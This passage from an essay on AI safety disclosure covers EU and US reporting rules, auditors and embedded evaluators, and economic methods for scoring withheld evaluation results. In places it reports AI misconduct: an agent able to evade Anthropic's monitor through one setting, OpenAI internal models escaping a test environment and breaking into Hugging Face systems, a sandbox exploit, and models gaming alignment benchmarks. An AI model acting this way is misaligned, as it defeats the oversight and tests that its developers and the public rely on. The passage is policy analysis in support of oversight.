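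Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must compare the risks with and without safeguards, a comparison that Bowen and colleagues found in only one of the six reports they examined. It must also include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random, which makes it harder to show the regulator only the model's best answers. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

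Signatories can't redact these reports except where national security law requires it. They can send the full report up to 15 working days late if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith and they provide an interim version that explains why they consider the risks acceptable.

The public gets much less information than the regulator. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. They don't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. A public evaluator will therefore often lack results that only a regulator has seen.

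Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

The Commission was due to gain the power to demand information and take other enforcement action on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules or gives an incomplete answer to a formal request for information. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

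### What the rules leave open

Everywhere, the developer first decides which results matter. In Europe, it judges which results are relevant, but the AI Office can then ask for a detailed description of every evaluation the developer conducted under the code, including the results. Developers must keep these records for at least ten years. In the American states, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a summary was inadequate or a statement was materially misleading.

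None of the state laws explicitly requires a developer to admit that it didn't run a test. They do require large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers should be able to tell if there were none. Readers still can't tell whether the developer skipped an internal test or hid the result, and in Dye's model this uncertainty keeps the value of silence above zero.

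The EU code comes closer, because developers must justify to the AI Office a decision to use no independent evaluator or to rely on a similar model's safety record. New York could also narrow the gap without a new law, because the office in charge of the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements. It could, for example, ask developers to list every test in their framework and mark each one as run or not run.

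Large developers send California summaries about their internal use of models, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. In their earlier paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about this use.

SB 53 requires a report if, for example, a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured, or a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Most incidents that developers have disclosed so far caused no injuries. According to Information Age, Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report it. The EU code is broader and requires developers to report serious cybersecurity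 breaches within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

### Complaints so far

The best-known complaint under SB 53 is more about a developer's safeguards than a missing score. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

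OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that this model could not. The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a company's own promises. OpenAI had not measured the model's autonomy directly, and doing so would have made the dispute easier to settle.

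No fine for omitting an AI safety result appears to have become public in the United States or Europe by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because regulators can't punish omissions they don't know about and have had little time to act. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the EU's enforcement powers for four. The FDA took more than 13 years to issue its first public notice about a missing clinical trial result.

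### Employees who know what is missing

Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a result exists. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

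This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across a hidden result would have to rely on more general laws. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem, but doesn't mention journalists or outside testers. Illinois has similar protections, while the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

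OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why the second limit could matter. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

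The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. A company can have good reasons to control what sensitive information reaches even a trusted evaluator. But the dispute could make other employees more cautious about what they tell outside testers, whichever account is right. SB 53's whistleblower section would not clearly protect an employee who told METR about a missing result, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the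 company.

### Auditors

An auditor can compare the published summaries with the developer's internal records. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can forbid copying and note-taking.

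The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describe any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy. The audit should detect a promised test that the developer skipped, or a bad result that it left out of its summary. It won't necessarily detect a dangerous gap in the framework, because the auditor checks only whether the developer complied.

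DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois law as the only American AI law that requires outside audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, but the final law does not require them. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia is studying a similar system.

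*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors sooner, by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know all the standards. The accord will help public evaluators only if these auditors look for omitted results and publish what they find.

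### Evaluators inside the company

Auditors mostly check a developer's claims. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they can also run tests that the developer never thought of. No law requires developers to host them, but Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting them.

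In one of two early trials, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring AI agents. The system checked only activity labelled as coming from one Anthropic product, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. An outsider's list of missing results could not have included either weakness, because nobody knew about them before the trial.

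The second trial followed an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Under the publication terms, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

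Evaluators' own reports can have gaps too. In its wider report on several companies, which includes findings from the Anthropic trial, METR says it removed some context without marking each omission.

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for publishing what embedded evaluators find:

| What the public learns | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even that a review took place | Lowest legal, commercial and reputational risk for the developer | No public pressure to fix problems |
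| That a review took place, with its purpose and dates | Some openness at little risk | Readers may take the review itself as a sign of safety |
| A summary of the findings | Readers learn the main conclusions and the limits on access | Readers can't check the evidence |
| A detailed report with evidence | Outsiders can judge the conclusions | More work and more risk of exposing sensitive information |

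They argue that limiting publicity may make developers more willing to take part. A company that expects an embarrassing report might refuse to let evaluators in, so demanding full disclosure could leave everyone with less information, just as penalties that discourage testing could. The argument is plausible but untested, and both early trials led to public reports. Charnock and colleagues themselves recommend detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redaction rights and no power for developers to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

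They also warn that a developer that decides when reviews take place may invite evaluators when it expects good news. Even if evaluators then published everything, their reports would overrepresent favourable moments. Continuous access would avoid this problem, and unannounced visits would reduce it.

One possible compromise is an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but not the announcement that a review took place. This may protect the developer less than it expects. Readers would know that findings existed, and if the developer could already redact trade secrets and security details, the most likely reason for blocking the rest would be embarrassment. By the logic of unraveling, sceptical readers should then assume that the findings were bad. The developer could prevent this only by keeping the whole review secret.

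## How should an evaluator score a missing result?

Even with new laws and auditors, anyone who rates an AI model from public documents will often find results missing. The scoring rule affects which results go missing as well as how much they count, because developers respond to it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out which rules still work once everyone knows them.

### Reporting more should never hurt

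*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models a decision-maker who relies on someone else's data, such as a regulator that approves drugs using the manufacturer's results. The manufacturer can leave results out but cannot falsify them. The regulator doesn't know which studies took place, so the manufacturer can always pretend that a missing study never happened.

They prove that a regulator's rule can work only if reporting more results never leaves the manufacturer worse off. Suppose an AI evaluator wants to give a low rating to developers with a bad deception score and a middling rating to those that never ran the test. A developer with a bad score will withhold it and get the middling rating, so no developer will receive the low one.

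A plan submitted before anyone sees the data allows better rules. In the simplest example, applied here to a drug, two studies each estimate the drug's effect with a standard error of 1. The first study takes place with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. The regulator wants to approve a useless drug no more than 5% of the time, while the manufacturer always wants approval. The percentages below assume this set-up and a true effect of 1 for a drug that works.

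| Rule | Approves a useless drug | Approves a drug that works |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: the regulator always sees both studies | 5.0% | 41% |
| Take whatever the manufacturer reports at face value | 7.5% | 36% |
| Approve only if the manufacturer reports both studies | 2.3% | 18% |
| Use the first study alone and ignore the second | 4.5% | 23% |
| Let the manufacturer say in advance which studies it can run, then require all of those | 4.8% | 31% |

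Taking reports at face value fails because a manufacturer with two studies can report the better one, or both together if that looks best. The problem grows with the number of studies, and with ten, the face-value rule approves a useless drug almost half the time. Requiring all ten studies is safe but approves fewer than 5% of drugs that work.

A plan does better because a manufacturer with only one study can say so before it knows the result. The regulator can then assume the worst about any planned result the manufacturer doesn't report, without penalizing it for a study it never had. Kasy and Spiess show that this approach is best in general. The manufacturer chooses any test that would approve useless drugs at most 5% of the time if all the data were available, and the regulator applies that test with worst-case values for any missing data.

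An AI evaluator cannot copy this completely. The 5% limit protects the regulator whichever test the manufacturer chooses, but nothing similar protects an average of safety scores, so a developer could raise its average by filling its plan with easy tests. The evaluator should therefore choose the tests and let the developer declare in advance only which ones it cannot run.

The timing of the plan matters too. In another of Kasy and Spiess's examples, an analyst plans to test two ways of motivating workers. If the analyst must use a simple plan and isn't sure that either experiment will go ahead, the best plan leaves one out. AI developers would likewise avoid committing to tests that they might not manage to run. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting developers finish the plan after they learn which tests are feasible but before they see any results.

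### Filling gaps with averages

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* applies the same principle to automated decisions. It defines a classifier as truthful if nobody can turn a rejection into an acceptance by leaving something out.

Truthful classifiers can penalize people whose results are missing for honest reasons. Suppose applicants to a college may take the SAT, the ACT or both. If the college accepts applicants who report only a high ACT score, it must also accept those with a high ACT score who hide a low SAT score. In the paper's example, the classifier with the fewest errors rejects everyone who reports only a high ACT score, although the college would ideally accept those who took only the ACT.

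The researchers also ran experiments with records of credit applicants from four countries. They deleted 20% of the entries at random to represent honest gaps, then let applicants hide anything that would hurt their chances. Half the applicants in each dataset deserved credit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Gaps filled with averages, honest applicants | Gaps filled with averages, strategic applicants | Truthful method |
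|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 81% | 72% | 81% |
| Germany | 66% | 55% | 65% |
| Poland | 78% | 50% | 77% |
| Taiwan | 70% | 50% | 67% |

Filling gaps with averages worked well until applicants responded by strategically hiding information. It then did no better than guessing in two of the four datasets. When applicants were honest, the truthful method in the table did at most three percentage points worse than averaging, and strategic hiding didn't affect it.

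That method codes each fact so that a higher number can only help the applicant, and counts a missing fact as zero. This is a form of worst-case imputation, but the method fits its weights and cutoff to data that contain honest gaps. An AI evaluator who scores blanks as zero should similarly set a pass mark that allows for some honest gaps, because a mark that suits complete reports may be too strict for incomplete ones.

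Colleges that make test scores optional also have to decide how to score a missing result. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025), in *Test-Optional Admissions*, analyse how a college should treat missing scores when the public may object to its decisions. In their model, the college treats a missing score as if it were a particular number, and applicants submit only scores above it. A college that chose a low enough number would therefore receive every score.

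Many colleges promise instead not to penalise applicants who withhold their scores. Dessein and colleagues interpret this as giving each of them the score that the rest of the application predicts, without considering why the score is missing. Applicants whose scores are lower than predicted then have a reason to withhold them.

A college may also prefer not to know its students' scores. Suppose it wants to admit a whole group of students whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, while the public would accept only those above 40. The public will object to each student below 40 if everyone can see the scores, but if nobody can, it will judge every student by the group's average of 50 and have no objection. A regulator or corporate buyer that has already decided to approve an AI model could have the same reason not to ask for its results.

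An evaluator without such a motive has little to gain from making results optional. In a companion paper, *The Test-Optional Puzzle* (2025), the same economists prove that, under broad conditions, a college that can commit to its admissions rule never does worse by requiring scores. It could require scores, ask applicants whether they would have submitted them voluntarily, and make the same decisions it would have made if scores were optional. The proof assumes that sitting the test costs nothing. Requiring an expensive test can deter good applicants, which is a serious concern for small AI developers.

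### Three rules for ten tests

In the ten-test example, the developer has published seven results with a mean of 0.80. Suppose it also holds one unpublished result. The table compares three ways of scoring the blanks, one of which uses the 0.24 from Dye's disclosure model.

| What the developer publishes | Skip blanks | Count blanks as 0 | Count blanks as 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven results | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.632 |
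| The seven and a hidden 0.5 | 0.7625 | 0.61 | 0.658 |
| The seven and a hidden 0.1 | 0.7125 | 0.57 | 0.618 |

If the evaluator skips blanks, the developer loses by publishing either result. If blanks count as 0.24, it gains by publishing the 0.5 but not the 0.1. The developer has a reason to publish both only if blanks count as zero. For safety, the 0.1 is the more important result to publish.

Zero is nevertheless a poor estimate of most missing results. The correct average is 0.24 if the developer has a 90% chance of holding each missing result, scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the published scores don't help predict the missing ones. Other assumptions can change the verdict, and a single number would hide this uncertainty. If the chance that the developer holds each result is 99%, the overall mean falls to 0.587. If the chance is 90% but comparable models all score between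 0.6 and 1, the mean is 0.77, which is above the pass mark of 0.70.

Evaluators should therefore publish an incentive score and a safety estimate separately. The incentive score counts unexcused missing results as zero, and any consequences for poor reporting depend on it. The safety estimate gives a range, a best guess and the assumptions behind them. In this example, the incentive score is 0.56. The safety estimate runs from 0.56 to 0.86 if the evaluator assumes nothing about the missing results.

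The two numbers affect each other, because a stronger incentive to publish leaves fewer bad results hidden and so raises the fair value of a blank. If buyers weighted both numbers equally, the disclosure cutoff in Dye's model would be about 0.13 and the fair value of a blank about 0.26. The developer would then publish a hidden result of 0.2 but still withhold the 0.1. An evaluator should revise the safety estimate after seeing how developers respond to the incentive score.

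### A scoring procedure

The evaluator can produce both numbers in six steps.

1. **Fix the list of tests in advance.** Name the version, the settings and the number of runs for each test. Developers can request exemptions, but only before anyone could know the result. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which examines how to compare models' safety without a known right answer, recommends that whoever maintains such a test be independent of the companies it rates.

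2. **Require a status for every test.** The developer marks each one as published, run but withheld, or not run, and gives a reason for anything it hasn't published. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes a similar form for benchmark results. One of its four fields covers contamination, in which a model gets hold of test material that it should not have. "Not controlled" is a proper answer there, and a validator flags claims of control that lack support, such as those for tests run with network access on. "Not run" should likewise be an acceptable answer for an exempted test. If it were acceptable for every test, developers with bad results would use it too.

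3. **Accept confidential proof.** A developer can show a withheld result to an auditor or regulator, who confirms publicly that it is above some threshold. The evaluator then counts the threshold as the score.

4. **Fill the remaining blanks twice,** once for the incentive score and once for the safety estimate.

5. **Publish the range and the tipping point** beside the best guess.

6. **Give late results partial credit.** Late publication should earn less than punctual publication but always more than continued silence. Developers that correct their own honest mistakes should lose nothing.

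The fourth step could use these values:

| Status | Incentive score | Safety estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The score | The score |
| Withheld, with proof that it is at least 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Withheld, without proof | 0 | 0 to 1, probably low |
| Not run, exempted in advance | Left out of the average | 0 to 1, probably near the average for similar models |
| Not run, no exemption | 0 | 0 to 1, depending on the reason |
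| No status given | 0 | 0 to 1, and no better than "withheld, without proof" |

The last row follows from Kasy and Spiess's principle. If leaving the status blank led to a better estimate than honestly answering "withheld", developers would stop filling in the form. A developer could still lie by marking a hidden result as "not run", so someone has to check the answers against the developer's computing records.

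Suppose the three blanks in the ten-test example have different explanations. The evaluator exempted the developer in advance from an expensive biology test. The developer ran a hacking test and withheld the result, but an auditor confirmed that the score is at least 0.60. The developer gave no status for a deception test.

The incentive score covers nine tests and is (5.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 9 = 0.69, just below the pass mark. The safety estimate covers all ten and ranges from 0.62 to 0.86. The evaluator's best guess might use 0.5 for the biology test, 0.60 for the hacking test and 0.09 for the deception test, because a developer that refuses to answer almost certainly has a result. The overall estimate is then 0.68. If the hacking score is exactly 0.60, the biology and deception scores must average at least 0.40 for the model to pass.

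Three months later, the developer publishes a deception score of 0.45. If a late result counts for 80% of its value, the incentive score rises to 0.73, compared with 0.74 if the developer had published on time. The safety estimate uses the full 0.45, because a late result is no less accurate. Its range narrows to 0.665–0.805, with a best guess of 0.715. The model now passes on both best guess and incentive score, unless the evaluator requires more than 0.45 on the deception test itself.

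The 80% is arbitrary. A lower figure would encourage developers to publish on time, but it would also give those that missed the deadline less reason to publish at all.

### Objections

**Small developers cannot afford every test.** Suppose a small company runs four of the ten tests and averages 0.85 on them. Counting the other six as zero lowers its average to 0.34, however safe its model is.

Exemptions would raise the small company's incentive score to 0.85, while its safety estimate would still range from 0.34 to 0.94. The range is wide because a buyer knows less about this model, not to punish the company. Evaluators can also shorten the list for models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous, or help to pay for tests. Similarly, American students on low incomes can have the $60 SAT fee waived, as Dessein and colleagues note.

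No rule can completely protect a company whose results are missing for honest reasons. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* compares such cases to that of immigrants who cannot get a credit card because they have no credit history. If an applicant could succeed without providing any information, every applicant could succeed by hiding everything.

**Some details are too dangerous to publish.** That is rarely a good reason to withhold the score itself, since testers can publish results and keep their attack prompts secret, as Maple and colleagues did. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and a formal procedure for deciding when information is too dangerous to release.

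Confidential proof works only if the person who checks it is free to report what they found. None of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. An agreement with an auditor should therefore guarantee at least the auditor's right to publish the threshold, or to announce that the developer failed to meet it.

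In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because readers cannot judge the quality of an investigation from its verdict alone. Cotra worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which described its methods but did not include its prompts. A confirmed threshold is much less informative than that report. It can reasonably replace one missing score, but not a public account of how dangerous a model is.

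**A fixed list may omit the worst results** because it covers only dangers that people anticipated. Anthropic's disclosure that its model had exploited a flaw in its sandbox might not fit any entry. If the evaluator lowered the incentive score for such findings, developers who disclosed them would score lower than those who hid them.

The evaluator should leave voluntary reports of unexpected problems out of the incentive score but use them in the safety estimate. This reduces the penalty for candour but doesn't remove it, because buyers will still see the bad news. A legal duty to report alarming findings, like the one American chemical companies have, would capture some of the findings that a list misses. Outside reviewers can also ask for additional results, a possibility that Kasy and Spiess leave out of their model.

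**Developers will learn to score well on the list.** A developer can publish every result and still have a dangerous model if it trained the model to do well on those tests. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught their models to game alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a related problem, "safetywashing", where companies satisfy formal measures that do little to improve safety. It recommends that disclosure rules focus on outcomes that matter instead of long lists of indicators.

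Secret questions, regular changes to the list and tests run by outsiders would make gaming harder, but they would also make scores from different years harder to compare. A better rule for blanks cannot prevent gaming, and it may make gaming worse by increasing the reward for a high score on every listed test. The evaluator should describe the safety estimate as a range of likely scores on these tests, not as the probability that the model is safe.

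An average can hide a rare but serious failure, which is another reason to ask for the worst result in each category. Navaie argues that, for safety claims, the 0.1% of cases a system fails are more informative than a benchmark score of 99.9%.

**The harm to a developer from publishing a result may outweigh any gain in score.** When missing results count as zero, publishing a score of 0.5 raises the developer's total by 0.05, but publishing 0.1 raises it by only 0.01. The reward is smallest for the worst results, which are also the most likely to lead to lawsuits or a delayed release.

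A fixed credit for publishing would help. Suppose the evaluator gives each published result 0.2 plus 80% of its score, and still gives a blank zero. Publishing a score of 0.1 now raises the total by 0.028, almost three times as much as before. To keep the standard the same for a developer that publishes everything, the evaluator would raise the pass mark from 0.70 to 0.76.

Even this won't persuade a developer to disclose a bad result if it expects to lose a major customer over it. Only a legal duty to disclose, a confidential reporting route or a whistleblower is likely to bring out such a result. The evaluator can still lower the safety estimate when a developer has an unusually strong motive to hide bad news.

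### Academic researchers

University researchers often test models built by someone else, so they have no product to protect. They may leave out results because they ran out of money, lost access to the model or couldn't fit everything into a journal article.

Academic researchers also have different reasons from developers to be selective. A researcher who studies deception may get more attention for showing that a model deceives its users than for finding no deception. Navaie describes weak rewards for negative results in AI research generally. The missing results in an academic paper may therefore show safer behaviour than the published ones, whereas a developer's missing results are more likely to show less safe behaviour.

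The worst-case value depends on what the author wants to prove. Suppose an author registers ten scenarios and reports seven, in which a model deceived its users 60% of the time on average. For a developer who claims the model is safe, the worst case is that it always deceived users in the missing three, which raises the overall rate to 72%. For a researcher who claims that deception is common, the worst case is that the model never deceived users in those three, which lowers the rate to 42%. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the model is should report the range from 42% to 72%.

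Incomplete reporting appears to be common in academic work too, although the evidence is thin. In a pilot study, Navaie, working alone, graded ten papers on AI alignment and judged that only one met the standard for complete reporting. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited independent verification of its main claim. A larger study with a second grader is under way.

Lack of money is a much better excuse for a missing result than lack of space. A researcher can put ten scores in an online appendix even if the journal has no room to discuss them, but may be unable to run another experiment once a grant has ended. A funder or journal that demanded every test on a long list could discourage good researchers who can afford only a few.

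Holding academics to their own preregistered plan would be fairer than holding them to a list designed for large companies. In the plan, the researcher could rank the experiments by priority and mark which ones to drop if money runs short. If the researcher later omits the cheapest, highest-priority experiment but reports the others, lack of money is an unlikely explanation. Plans take time to write, which Kasy and Spiess leave out of their model, so a one-page list would be more realistic for a small project than a detailed protocol.
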